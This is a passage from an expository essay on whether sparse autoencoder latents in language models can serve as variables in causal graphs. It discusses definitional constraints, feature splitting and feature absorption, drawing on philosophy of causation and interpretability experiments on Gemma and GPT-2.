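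Baumgartner makes this objection about mental causes. Suppose a decision supervenes on a brain state, and the brain state causes an arm to move. One graph has arrows to the movement from both the decision and the brain state, and another has an arrow only from the brain state. The graphs make different predictions only if someone changes the decision while holding the brain state fixed, which is impossible. No experiment can therefore favour either graph, yet the amended theory always yields the one with the extra arrow. Baumgartner argues that this result rests either on an unsupported assumption that higher-level properties are never causally idle or on a convention about how to draw graphs. A convention of drawing the fewest arrows possible would leave the decision out.

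Woodward replies that if the two graphs agree about every possible intervention, they represent the same causal structure, and it is a mistake to ask which one is correct. This won't satisfy someone who thinks that a decision has causal powers beyond those of the brain state. But that dispute hardly matters for definitional relations, because Baumgartner accepts that total cholesterol is nothing more than its components and has no separate powers that could interfere with a test. He says the same about red and scarlet. If a pigeon pecks at anything red, we can test whether red makes it peck without holding scarlet fixed.

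Woodward's reply therefore works for "mathematics" and "algebra", but it makes the arrows less informative. An arrow from the parent, "mathematics", to the output means that changing the parent, along with whatever must change with it, can change the output. The parent may contribute nothing beyond what its children contribute, so the arrows from "mathematics" and "algebra" to the output don't necessarily represent two mechanisms.

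### Are the experiments confounded?

Baetu objects to the experiments themselves. A controlled experiment supports a causal conclusion by ruling out other explanations. If an intervention changes both a psychological state and the brain state it supervenes on, either change could explain the result, so the experiment is confounded. According to Baetu, no argument about what experimenters are entitled to ignore can make a confounded experiment conclusive. The same objection applies to replacing a text about algebra with one about cookery, which removes both "algebra" and "mathematics".

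The best reply is Weslake's argument that a variable can be a confounder only if someone could manipulate it independently of the suspected cause. Without this rule, no experiment could identify a cause, because anyone can define a new variable in terms of an old one. For example, temperature in Fahrenheit would confound a study of heatstroke that measured temperature in Celsius. Weslake adds that the rule doesn't make every necessitated property a cause, since a property still has to make a difference to the effect. In our model, geometry is necessitated but isn't a cause, because changing it alone never changes the output.

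This reply is persuasive when the relation is definitional, but Baetu also questions whether the relation in Woodward's main example is definitional. The equation of total cholesterol with HDL plus LDL could simply define total cholesterol, in which case we learn nothing about the body from it. It could also mean that the blood carries all its cholesterol in those two forms, which is a claim that tests could refute, and which is incomplete because it leaves out VLDL.

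Baetu suggests a different experiment that compares two similar groups and changes LDL in only one. The researcher doesn't have to hold HDL or total cholesterol fixed, or even know that they exist. This is a good way to measure an intervention's overall effect, but it doesn't replace constraints for someone drawing a causal graph. An arrow in the graph represents a direct cause, and testing for one requires deciding which other variables to hold fixed.

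### Knowing the constraints in advance

This view requires knowing which relations are definitional before drawing the graph. Baetu raises this as a further objection to Woodward, whose amendment exempts only non-causal relations, so applying it requires the experimenter to recognise them. Dong notes that researchers often don't know beforehand that a variable combines components with different effects. They may suspect it only when studies of the same variable give inconsistent results.

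Omitting a constraint can reverse the arrows in the inferred graph. In *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, Casini, Moneta and Capasso imagine that HDL causes one disease, LDL causes another, and HDL and LDL vary independently. A researcher records only the diseases and total cholesterol. Each disease is correlated with the total, but the diseases are independent of each other. Among patients with the same total, however, the diseases are dependent, because a patient with less HDL must have more LDL. Standard search algorithms infer from this pattern that both diseases cause total cholesterol.

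Casini and colleagues propose a way to detect such variables from data. An ordinary variable has some random variation of its own, while a sum varies only because its components do. Independent component analysis, a statistical technique, can separate these sources of variation under certain assumptions, including that they aren't normally distributed. In the example, total cholesterol has no variation of its own, which identifies it as a combination of other quantities. But a variable controlled by a noiseless physical mechanism would look the same, so someone still has to decide whether the relation is a definition or a cause.

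Adding a constraint that doesn't belong is also a mistake, and it may be harder to notice. Suppose a researcher sees that "as/like" always occurs with French loan words in French Wikipedia and adds this as a constraint. The model then has no solution in which "as/like" occurs without French loan words, so any claim about what would happen in that case is vacuously true. The researcher gets no warning that the case is possible and that an experiment could test it.

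Some relations hold only until somebody intervenes. In *Beyond Structural Causal Models*, Blom, Bongers and Mooij (2019) study a chemical reaction in which the amounts of free enzyme and enzyme bound to other molecules add up to a constant, unless an experimenter sets either amount. Their models allow a constraint to lapse under particular interventions, whereas the constraints of Beckers and colleagues hold under every intervention. Blom and colleagues acknowledge that their models don't yet have the intuitive graphical interpretation of standard ones, which is a serious drawback for someone who wants a causal graph.

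For some pairs of features, the constraint is easy to write. Spelling alone establishes that "short" starts with S. A constraint such as P = max(C₁, C₂) is harder to write because the list of children has to be complete. Suppose a researcher lists only algebra and geometry as children of mathematics. A text about statistics alone would then have mathematics present with both children absent, and the model would treat this combination as impossible even though such texts are common.

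## The view that latents are separate quantities and only their labels overlap

A researcher can experiment on latents without a complete list of a parent feature's children, because a program can set each latent's activation to any value independently of the others. People who defend latents as causal variables for this reason agree that the word "short" must start with S. But they regard this as a fact about words, and the variables in a causal graph of latents are numbers.

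### Setting two latents separately

The argument is strongest for an idealised pair of latents. One tracks the parent, "starts with S", and has activation z₁ and decoder direction f₁. The other tracks the child, "short", and has activation z₂ and decoder direction f₂. The two directions have length 1 and are perpendicular. Leaving out all other latents, the reconstruction is

x̂ = z₁f₁ + z₂f₂.

| z₁ (starts with S) | z₂ ("short") | Reconstruction | Example |
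|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | "table" |
| 1 | 0 | f₁ | "sand" |
| 1 | 1 | f₁ + f₂ | "short" |
| 0 | 1 | f₂ | no word |

The last row is easy to produce. The researcher gives the network the word "short" and ablates the parent latent, which leaves (f₁ + f₂) − f₁ = f₂. The later layers process this vector like any other. Reading it along f₁ gives 0 and along f₂ gives 1, so the edit has removed the parent's contribution and left the child's unchanged.

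This experiment can answer a question that no choice of word could, which is whether the equation for the answer is A = P or A = max(P, C). Suppose the network's score for the answer "S" is

Y = az₁ + bz₂ + cz₁z₂,

where a is the effect of the parent latent alone, b is the effect of the child latent alone, and c is an extra effect when both are active. The word "sand" gives a, and "short" gives a + b + c. Comparing words therefore reveals the sum b + c but neither number separately. Running the network on f₂ alone gives b.

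If a = 1 and b = c = 0, the score equals z₁, which matches the first equation. If a = b = 1 and c = −1, the score equals max(z₁, z₂), which matches the second. Both equations give every word the same score, so only the last row shows whether the child latent can raise the score by itself. This setting of the latents has a definite result, unlike the corresponding intervention on Martha's greeting, which was meaningless.

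This shows only that the latents can be set independently in a network with an autoencoder inserted. The original network has activations but no list of latents. Because latents usually outnumber the activation's dimensions, some different settings of the latents decode to the same activation, so the later layers can't respond to them differently. Our pair avoids this because different values of z₁ and z₂ always give different vectors. But in a graph of thousands of latents, a researcher can't assume that every latent makes a separate contribution.

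Real directions may not be perpendicular. If f₂ lies partly along f₁, f₂ alone still gives a positive reading for the parent. After feature absorption, the child latent also carries the parent's direction.

### Claims about latents and claims about words

But people interpret a causal graph by its labels, so the overlap still affects what they take the graph to mean. If a researcher reports that "short" raises the score for "S" even without "starts with S", the claim doesn't apply to any word, because "short" always starts with S.

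A defender can reply that a word can have a property without being represented as having it. A child may recognise "short" on a sign without knowing which letter it starts with, and a network could likewise represent a word as "short" without representing it as starting with S. The labels would then be abbreviations for states of the network, and definitions don't prevent a network from being in one state without the other.

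This reply answers the charge of contradiction, but the graph now describes how the network processes words and supports no conclusion about the words themselves. The label "short" is also still ambiguous. Researchers choose labels by looking at the texts on which a latent fires, and in the ideal case the parent latent is active on all of those texts too. The child latent could therefore mean "is the word 'short'" or "differs from other S-words in the way that 'short' does". These descriptions agree on every word and differ only when z₁ is 0. Under the second description, f₂ alone doesn't represent the word "short".

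### Child features as offsets from their parents

Some evidence supports reading a child as a difference from its parent. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) studies the vectors that represent general and specific concepts. It starts from a condition much like independent fixability, calling two concepts causally separable if the model's output is well defined for every combination of their values. Language (French or English) and gender (male or female) are separable, but "animal" and "bird" are not, because every bird word is also an animal word.

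Park and colleagues then ask what adding a vector for "animal" to an activation should do. It should make animal words more likely without changing the relative probability of birds and mammals. From requirements of this kind they prove that, if such vectors exist,

ℓ_animal · (ℓ_bird − ℓ_animal) = 0,

where ℓ is the vector for a concept. The vector for "bird" is therefore the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular offset, which represents what distinguishes birds from other animals.

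The offset behaves like f₂ in our example. Activating it without the parent means whatever makes birds different from other animals, with no animal for it to apply to. That is odd but not contradictory, as "a bird that is not an animal" would be. But activating a latent whose decoder direction is the full "bird" vector also adds the whole "animal" vector, so later layers receive the animal direction even if an experimenter sets the "animal" latent to 0. Park and colleagues point out that researchers who use sparse autoencoders hope to find features for "animal", "mammal" and "bird", whose full vectors point in similar directions and may be hard to separate. They suggest that offsets would separate cleanly and be just as easy to interpret.

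They tested the theory on Gemma-2B, using 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. For the nouns, the cosine between a parent vector and its child's offset was close to 0, as predicted, which means the two were nearly perpendicular. They also calculated that adding a vector pointing from "plant" to "animal" raised the logits of animal words by 5.13 on average relative to those of plant words, but changed the average gap between reptile and mammal words by only −0.06.

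Although the average shift was small, the standard deviation was 1.22, so many individual pairs of words must have shifted by about one logit. The calculation also applies only to the final layer, where adding a vector changes the difference between two logits by the same amount regardless of the text.

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues object that this geometry appears almost everywhere. They found similar results for joy and sadness, which are opposites, for categories made of random objects, and for untrained word vectors. They attribute this to the number of dimensions and to whitening, a preliminary step that rescales the space so that word vectors vary equally in every direction.

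Their simplest example has six tokens in six dimensions, and whitening makes all six vectors perpendicular. Call the first three tokens (a, b and c) "bleggs", and call a on its own a "lant". Under the scaling that Park and colleagues use, the vector for "blegg" is (a + b + c)/3 and the vector for "lant" is a. The offset is perpendicular to the parent:

(a + b + c)/3 · (a − (a + b + c)/3) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0.

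The result holds even though the categories are invented. (Golechha and colleagues use the sum a + b + c instead of the average, which gives −2, but their point survives the correction.)

Gemma-2B has about 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so whitening can't make all of its word vectors perpendicular. The final version of Park and colleagues' paper also includes a control relevant to the objection. They shuffled the vectors among the words and estimated each category from its own random 70% of words, so that a child's sample no longer lay entirely inside its parent's. The shuffled vectors then gave cosines of about −0.2, while the real ones stayed near 0. Two random vectors in this space typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of 0. The real and shuffled results probably differ because the real "animal" vector also picks out animal words that were missing from the sample, which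 a shuffled vector can't do. Real categories therefore have structure that invented ones lack, although perpendicular offsets alone are weak evidence of it.

This structure could come from simple word statistics. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, built artificial vectors from a formula in which words co-occur less often the further apart they are in WordNet. The offsets were again close to perpendicular to their parents, and replacing the parents with shuffled ones changed the result substantially. Because these vectors come from a co-occurrence table that performs no task, perpendicular offsets don't show that a language model uses a parent and an offset as separate variables.

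Autoencoders usually work on layers before the last one. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) studies hierarchies in those layers, including names that span several tokens, such as Babe Ruth as a baseball player. According to Nava and Wyart, the paper shows that a linear transformation can predict the representation of a general concept from that of a specific one. This result is compatible with perpendicular offsets but doesn't require them.

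### Combinations that no text produces

Setting z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 1 may reveal little about how the network normally works, even with accurate labels. The encoder computes all the latents from a single activation vector, so a text that changes one will often change others. If no text produces a combination, the later layers never receive it in training or ordinary use.

In the equation for Y, all networks with the same a and b + c give the same scores on every word. Training adjusts a network only according to its output on text. If only these scores affected training, it would not favor one value of b over another, and the value an experimenter measures could be a side effect of how the network handles something else.

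Defenders of this view can reply that good experiments often create unusual states, as when someone pushes a barometer's needle down on a fine day and produces a reading that the weather would not. The later layers compute a fixed function, and b is a fact about that function whether or not it can be measured from any text. This is a good defense if a researcher wants to know how the later layers work. But if the goal is to explain the answer to a real prompt, b matters only as part of b + c, which can already be measured from ordinary words.

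Experimenters can reduce the problem by copying each value from a real prompt instead of choosing it themselves. The individual values are then realistic, and only their combination is new.

### Changing a city's country but not its continent

In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) used this method on facts about cities. A city's country determines its continent by geography, not by definition. They selected 40 cities for which the model correctly predicted the country and continent. For each pair of cities, they ran the model on a prompt about one city and replaced the values of selected latents with those from a prompt about the other.

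For example, copying the latents for "country" from Tokyo to Paris should make the model place Paris in Japan but still in Europe. Copying the latents for "continent" should make it place Paris in Asia but still in France. The 40 cities give 1,600 ordered pairs for each task, including pairs of a city with itself. Chaudhary and Geiger used 70% of the pairs to learn which latents to copy and 20% to test the choice.

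The comparison included four autoencoders and two other ways of dividing up the activation. The baseline copies individual neurons. The other method, distributed alignment search (DAS), rotates the activation into new coordinates and learns from examples of the desired edits. Because of this extra supervision, its score indicates what a good set of directions could achieve. The table gives the results for changing the country and keeping the continent.

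| What was copied | Country changed (layer 1) | Continent kept (layer 1) | Average (layer 1) | Average (layer 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 96% | 46% | 71% | 73% |
| DAS directions | 94% | 93% | 94% | 94% |
| OpenAI latents | 95% | 51% | 73% | 70% |
| Bloom latents | 49% | 36% | 43% | 64% |
| Apollo latents (end-to-end) | 84% | 24% | 54% | 44% |
| Apollo latents (end-to-end, also matching later layers) | 86% | 33% | 59% | 44% |

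Only the OpenAI autoencoder did about as well as neurons, and none did nearly as well as DAS. An average of about 70% may involve very little separation. Copying the entire activation would change every country correctly and still keep the continent whenever the two cities shared one. The neuron method came close to this at layer 1, where it copied 89% of the neurons to change the country and only 12% to change the continent.

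Poor reconstruction explains part of the result for some autoencoders. At layer 1, replacing the activation with the Bloom autoencoder's unedited reconstruction left the model with only 56% of its knowledge about the cities. The tests also date from 2024 and use a small model from 2019, so they are a poor guide to newer autoencoders.

The success of DAS is more relevant to the argument about separate quantities, because it made the model give contradictory answers, such as that Paris is in Japan and in Europe. If the later layers had computed the continent from the country representation that DAS changed, the continent would have changed to Asia. It usually didn't, which suggests that the model retrieves the two facts by separate routes from that point on. A contradictory edit can therefore provide causal information that an edit changing both facts together can't.

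The edit doesn't show that the model can make sense of a Japan that is in Europe, because each prompt required only one fact and the model never had to use both facts at once. Nearly every city in the test pairs must also have appeared in the training pairs, so the directions may not work for cities outside these 40.

A failed edit would be harder to interpret. If a model inferred a city's continent from its country, changing the country would correctly change the continent too, and the model would fail the test even if each fact had its own latent that tracked it perfectly. DAS rules out this explanation for the autoencoders in GPT-2 Small by showing that the two facts were separable at the same layers. Without such a comparison, a failure could be due to either the latents or the model's inference.

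### Steering concepts that don't overlap

Changing one latent can also affect concepts that have no logical connection to it. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Isolation to Entanglement* with four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). Different values of the same concept exclude each other, but the scores leave those pairs out. None of the concepts is nested inside another, and a sentence can combine any voice, tense, sentiment and domain, so this should be an easy case for the view that latents are separate quantities.

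A set of grammar rules generated 382,884 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences with known values for each concept. Mueller and colleagues trained several types of autoencoder on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Most latents responded to only one concept, so they looked well separated by observation alone. But information about a concept was spread across several latents. Classifiers that predicted a concept kept improving until they had at least 10 latents, so setting one latent to 0 wouldn't necessarily remove the concept.

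For each value of a concept, such as "past tense", they chose the latent with the largest estimated effect on it and set that latent to five times its maximum activation in the training data. They then used classifiers on the model's final layer to measure how far each concept moved. Two scores summarise the results:

- **Selectivity** is the effect of a latent on its own target divided by the sum of its effects on the values of other concepts.
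- **Independence** is the effect of a target's own latent divided by the sum of the effects that latents for other concepts have on that target.

When the concepts were almost uncorrelated in the training data, average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.33, and average independence was between 0.21 and 0.31. A selectivity of 0.25 means the unwanted effects add up to four times the intended one. Those effects are spread over seven to nine values of other concepts, so each value moved roughly half as much as the target on average. Some latents did much better, with a selectivity of up to 1.21.

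The large edits may have caused some of this interference. A latent at five times its maximum is outside the range of the training sentences, so the objection about settings that no text produces applies here even to a single latent. But the results still count against judging latents only by what they respond to, because changing latents that looked specific to one concept affected several other concepts.

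Mueller and colleagues also changed two latents at once. The combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with R² between 0.93 and 1.00 (where 1 means the sum predicts the combined effect perfectly). This corresponds to a c close to 0 in the equation for Y. If this also held for a parent and its child, researchers could calculate b by subtracting the score for "sand" from the score for "short" and would need the impossible combination only as a check. But none of the pairs in this study was a parent and child, and a network that has never received the child without the parent has had no training pressure to keep their effects additive.

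## Feature splitting and the choice of one level of detail

The number of latents in a dictionary partly determines whether it has separate latents for a general feature and its special cases. A small dictionary may have one latent for words that start with L, while a larger one has separate latents for words that start with a capital L and a lowercase l. A researcher drawing a causal graph has to decide which of these latents to use as variables.

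### Why a larger dictionary splits a feature

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) first described feature splitting in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They trained dictionaries of different sizes on a one-layer language model. One example is base64, a code that writes data as a string of mostly letters and digits. The 512-latent dictionary had one latent for base64, which seemed to fire on every part of such strings. The 4,096-latent dictionary had three. One fired mostly on letters, another mostly on digits, and the third on strings that decode into readable text. The 16,384-latent dictionary had many more.

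The split between letters and digits matches a difference in what the model should predict next. Neighbouring digits form a single token, so a token made of digits is never followed by another. Accordingly, the latent for digits raises the scores of digits much less than the latent for letters does.

The training loss explains why extra latents go to finer distinctions. Suppose the activation is p + q for a word with a small l and p − q for a word with a capital L. The vector p represents the letter and has length 4. The vector q represents the case, has length 3 and is perpendicular to p. Decoder directions have length 1.

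| Latents in the dictionary | Squared error | Active latents per word | Total activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, along p | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Two, along p + q and p − q | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Three, along p, q and −q | 0 | 2 | 7 |

A second latent removes the error without making more latents active. The third option also reconstructs every word perfectly and keeps the general latent for the letter. But it needs two active latents for each word, so the split has a lower sparsity penalty.

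Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal set of features, which a dictionary of unlimited size would find. On their account, these features form clusters of similar ones, and a small dictionary covers each cluster with fewer, less specific latents. If that is right, a dictionary's size sets its level of detail, and choosing the correct size matters less than it might seem. They also traced latents for mathematics and physics from one dictionary size to the next. Some latents split, but some in the larger dictionaries combined several from a smaller one, which fits the conjecture less well.

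### Detecting a split

One way to find a split is to test how many latents it takes to recognise a feature. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations, and a k-sparse probe may use only k latents. Chanin and colleagues first trained a probe on all the latents, with a penalty that pushed most of its weights towards zero. For each k from 1 to 15, they then trained a new probe on only the k latents with the largest weights. If adding one more latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03, they counted that latent as part of a split.

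The letter L gave a clear example of splitting. In a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for the first layer of Gemma-2-2B, latent 7112 appears to detect tokens that start with a lowercase l, and latent 7657 tokens that start with a capital L. The F1 score for "starts with L" rose noticeably when the probe could use two latents instead of one. The score for N hardly changed, so N had no split by this test. Splits were also more common in dictionaries with fewer active latents per input, so dictionary size isn't the only cause.

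Chanin and colleagues chose the threshold after looking at cases such as L, where a split raised F1 by only 0.05 to 0.1. If two latents each perfectly detected a different half of the words with L, adding the second would raise F1 from 0.67 to 1. Without false positives, an increase from 0.9 to 1 would mean that the first latent already caught 82% of the words, and an increase from 0.97 to 1 that it caught 94%. The test can therefore count a second latent as a split when it only detects a few exceptions, such as one common word. It also requires a researcher to choose the parent feature beforehand and label examples of it, so it can't discover splits that nobody thought to look for.

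### Finer latents and new ones

Larger dictionaries refine what smaller ones contain, and can also have latents for features that the smaller ones miss, such as particular chemical elements. Leask and colleagues developed a method called stitching to distinguish these two kinds of latent. They added a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured whether the reconstruction improved. If it did, they called the latent novel, because it carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the reconstruction got worse, they called the latent a reconstruction latent, because the smaller dictionary already represented much of the same information and the combined reconstruction now included it twice.

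A small dictionary with one latent along p has a squared error of 9 on a word with a lowercase l. Adding the latent along p + q changes the reconstruction to 2p + q and raises the error to 16. Replacing the general latent with both specific ones lowers the error to 0, so the finer latents are an improvement only when they replace the general one.

There are too many combinations of latents to test them all, so Leask and colleagues instead compared each latent's decoder direction with every direction in the smaller dictionary. They took the highest cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and counted the latent as novel if that similarity was below a threshold. After exploring the data, they set the threshold at 0.7 for GPT-2 Small and 0.4 for Gemma-2-2B. The gap between these values suggests that no single degree of similarity separates a new feature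 from a finer version of an old one. In the example, p + q has a similarity of 0.8 to p, so it would count as a reconstruction latent in GPT-2 Small.

They then went from a GPT-2 dictionary of 768 latents to one of 12,288 in four steps, doubling the size each time. In each step they first added the novel latents, which increased the number active per input, and then swapped groups of similar latents, which on average reduced it. Both changes improved the reconstruction on average. The smaller dictionaries' errors therefore came partly from missing features, not only from describing features too coarsely.

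Some reconstruction latents were similar to several latents in the smaller dictionary. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. If there are three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary can have six latents, one for each colour and each shape. A blue square then activates both "blue" and "square". A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, so only one is active at a time. The nine latents add no information, but they are sparser. If the directions for "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and equally long, the "blue square" direction has a similarity of 0.71 to each, so it counts as a finer version of both.

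To find such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. It breaks each direction into a few parts, which they call meta-latents. A latent for Einstein, for example, broke into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "prominent figures", among others. The parts were often similar to latents in smaller dictionaries. Leask and colleagues conclude that larger dictionaries are unlikely to produce a single correct set of units, and they recommend trying several sizes to see which suits the task. Their results support this conclusion for current autoencoders, but don't show that the parts are the true units, because the second autoencoder must also be sparse and could combine features in the same way.

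A latent's parts are not always related to it by definition. A blue square is blue by definition, so "blue" and "blue square" cannot vary independently. But Einstein could have become a violinist instead of a scientist, so a causal model can contain both "Einstein" and "scientist", even if the "Einstein" latent's direction is partly made of the "scientist" latent's direction.

### Splits without a clear meaning

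The latents for a small l and a capital L are easy to name, but some splits have no obvious meaning. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The right answer is the name that occurs only once, Mary. One property the model uses is whether this name comes first or second in the opening clause. Autoencoders trained on these sentences tended to use many more than two latents for such two-valued properties, and the extra latents had no clear interpretation. Makelov and colleagues call this over-splitting and reproduced it in simple artificial data.

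They also had evidence that the model doesn't need so many distinctions. For comparison, they built a dictionary by hand with one vector for each value of each property. For example, the vector for "Mary is the answer" was the average activation over sentences with that answer minus the average over all sentences. This dictionary reconstructed the activations well enough for the task and allowed precise edits to the model's answers. It needed only two vectors for the order of the names, so the additional latents probably come from how autoencoders learn.

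Researchers can still control the model when features are over-split. In a version published a year later under the same title, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) found that some newer types of autoencoder, trained on the task's own sentences, allowed edits about as effective as those made with the hand-built dictionary. But the latents edited in this test can differ from sentence to sentence. A causal variable has to mean the same thing in every sentence, so a dictionary could do well on the test and still have no latent that works as a variable for the order of the names.

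### One variable with several values

Feature splitting can leave a causal graph with variables that can't vary independently. This can happen when a researcher combines latents from dictionaries of different sizes. For example, "starts with L" from a small dictionary is the parent of "starts with capital L" from a large one. Using a single dictionary avoids this overlap, but one dictionary can also contain both a parent and its child, as with the "starts with S" and "short" latents in Gemma.

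The other problem arises within a dictionary. A word can't start with both a small l and a capital L, so two yes-or-no variables for these features also break the requirement of independent fixability. Here Halpern and Hitchcock offer a solution. Their rule against logically related variables has a counterpart, which is that the values of a single variable should exclude each other. Instead of two variables, the model can have one:

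- K = 0 if the word starts with another letter
- K = 1 if it starts with a small l
- K = 2 if it starts with a capital L

Every combination of values is now possible, because K can take each of its three values whatever values the other variables have. To set K to 1 in the network, an experimenter gives latent 7112 an activation typical of words with a lowercase l and sets latent 7657 to 0. To set K to 0, the experimenter sets both latents to 0. An intervention on K is a joint intervention on the two latents, and it never makes both active. However, K ignores how strongly a latent fires. If that strength changes the output, the modeller needs to give K more values or add a separate variable for strength.

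This solution works if the children exclude each other and K has a value for every case, including the one where they are all absent. Halpern and Hitchcock give an example where these conditions fail. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. Suppose one variable is 1 if Suzy's rock hits the bottle and 0 if Billy's does. The model then can't represent both rocks hitting or both missing. Setting the variable to 0 replaces Suzy's hit with Billy's, so the bottle breaks either way, and the model can't show that Suzy's throw broke it.

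Algebra and geometry are like the two rocks, because a text can be about either, both or neither. A single variable covering both subjects would need four values, and one covering ten subjects that can occur in any combination would need 1,024. A combined variable would also hide what each subject contributes, since moving from "neither" to "both" changes both subjects at once. Subjects that can occur in any combination can instead be separate variables, as long as the model leaves out their parent, which here is mathematics.

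Coloured shapes allow a similar choice. The nine latents of the larger dictionary are mutually exclusive, so they could be the values of a single variable. The six latents of the smaller dictionary fit two variables, colour and shape, with three values each. Both causal models distinguish the same nine cases, but the second lets us hold shape fixed and test the effect of colour. The smaller dictionary is therefore better for a causal graph here, even though the larger one is sparser.

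The base64 latents are harder to handle because the children only partly overlap. A token can't be made entirely of letters and entirely of digits, but either kind can belong to a string that decodes into readable text. A modeller might try one variable for the type of character and another for whether the string decodes into text. Both would also need a value for tokens outside base64, and whenever one had this value the other would have to have it too, so the two variables would still be related by definition. Leaving aside tokens that mix letters and digits, a single variable with five values would work: one for tokens outside base64 and four for the combinations of character type and content. Writing down those values requires knowing what each latent stands for, which took Bricken and colleagues some investigation even with only three latents. Nobody knows which of the unnamed latents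 that Makelov and colleagues found exclude each other.

### When finer detail can be ignored

A variable with many values keeps all the detail, but a causal graph may not need it. Woodward's *Downward Causation and Levels* gives a test for when a coarse variable can replace finer ones. The coarse variable and the finer ones must each make a difference to the effect. The experimenter then intervenes to fix the coarse variable and changes the finer ones in ways consistent with its value. If the effect stays the same, the finer variables are irrelevant to it given the coarse variable's value, which Woodward calls conditional independence.

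His example is the temperature of a gas, which depends on the motion of an enormous number of molecules. Many different arrangements of these molecules produce the same temperature, and the differences between those arrangements have almost no effect on the pressure. Someone explaining the pressure can therefore use the temperature and ignore the molecules. Total cholesterol cannot be used this way to explain heart disease, because the risk at a given total depends on how much of it is LDL.

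The test suits parent and child features because the experimenter changes the children only in ways that the parent's value allows, which rules out impossible combinations. A parent feature passes if all of its children have the same effect, and adding the parent has a definite result under the same condition.

The result also depends on which effect the graph is meant to explain. If the model always answers correctly, "lemon" and "London" both give "L" in the spelling prompts of Chanin and colleagues, where the answer is always a capital letter. A prompt that asked the model to copy the first character exactly as written would give "l" for "lemon" and "L" for "London".

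| Word | K | Starts with L | Asked for the letter, answers "L" | Asked to copy the character, answers "L" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table" | 0 | no | no | no |
| "lemon" | 1 | yes | yes | no |
| "London" | 2 | yes | yes | yes |

The parent passes the test when the prompt asks for the letter. If a word starts with L, changing a small l to a capital doesn't affect the answer, so the graph can have one yes-or-no variable for "starts with L". The parent fails when the prompt asks for an exact copy, because setting "starts with L" to "yes" doesn't determine the answer. The graph then needs K with its three values. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a similar case in which a door opens only if someone pushes it hard, but any push sets off an alarm. A yes-or-no variable for a hard push is enough to explain the door, but explaining the alarm as well takes three values, for no push, a normal push and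 a hard push.

A real network's output may depend on whether a letter is uppercase or lowercase even when the correct answer is the same, so the researcher has to run the test. Starting from the word "lemon", they could set latent 7112 to 0 and latent 7657 to a value typical of capitalised words, then measure the score for "L". This swaps one child for the other and leaves the parent present. Suppose the swap changes the score by 0.2, while setting both latents to 0 lowers it by 5. Case then has a small effect, so a strict version of the test would reject the parent.

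Woodward allows looser versions, in which the finer variables are irrelevant for almost all values or for the values most likely to occur, or the coarse variable accounts for most of the variation in the effect. Interventions on the coarse variable then become slightly ambiguous. A researcher who accepts a difference of 0.2 should report it, since someone else may need a more exact graph.

Passing the test makes the coarse variable permissible, but Woodward doesn't claim that it gives a better explanation than the finer ones. Its practical advantage is that a graph with fewer variables is easier to test and read. Using a coarse variable is especially helpful for over-splitting, because the test doesn't require a name for each child. If many latents respond to the order of two names and all have the same effect once the order is fixed, a researcher can group them under one variable without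 knowing what distinguishes them.

In a large graph, a parent is less likely to pass, because later latents also count as effects and the parent has to pass for each one its children influence. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for the word "the" in mathematical writing, which raises the scores of words such as "denominator" and "theorem". A finer latent for "the" in texts on machine learning favours "dataset" and "classifier" instead. The general latent may be enough to explain why the next word is a noun, but not why it is "dataset". A graph that includes both effects needs the finer distinction.

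## Feature absorption and the mismatch between a latent and its label

A general latent can represent a parent feature in a causal graph only if it fires whenever that feature is present. Feature absorption breaks this condition. For example, Gemma's "starts with S" latent does not fire on "short". Chanin and colleagues show that absorption follows from the loss that autoencoders minimise.

### Why absorption lowers the training loss

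Their proof uses two perpendicular directions of length 1, f₁ for the parent feature and f₂ for the child. An input with only the parent has the activation f₁, and an input with both has f₁ + f₂. The child never occurs alone. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

| Latent | Encoder row | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | f₁ − δf₂ | f₁ |
| Child | f₂ | f₂ + δf₁ |

The encoder takes the dot product of each row with the activation and replaces negative results with 0. If δ is 0, each latent represents only its own feature. As δ rises, the child latent adds more of the parent feature's direction to the reconstruction, and the parent latent responds less when the child feature is present.

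For an input with only the parent, the parent latent's activation z₁ is 1 and the child latent's activation z₂ is 0, so the reconstruction is f₁. For an input with both features,

z₁ = (f₁ − δf₂) · (f₁ + f₂) = 1 − δ

z₂ = f₂ · (f₁ + f₂) = 1

and the reconstruction is

(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂.

The reconstruction is perfect whatever the value of δ, so the reconstruction error gives training no reason to prefer one value to another. The sparsity penalty does. The two activations add up to 1 when the parent occurs alone and to 2 − δ when both features occur. If p₁₀ is the probability of the parent alone and p₁₁ the probability of both, the expected sparsity cost is

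p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀.

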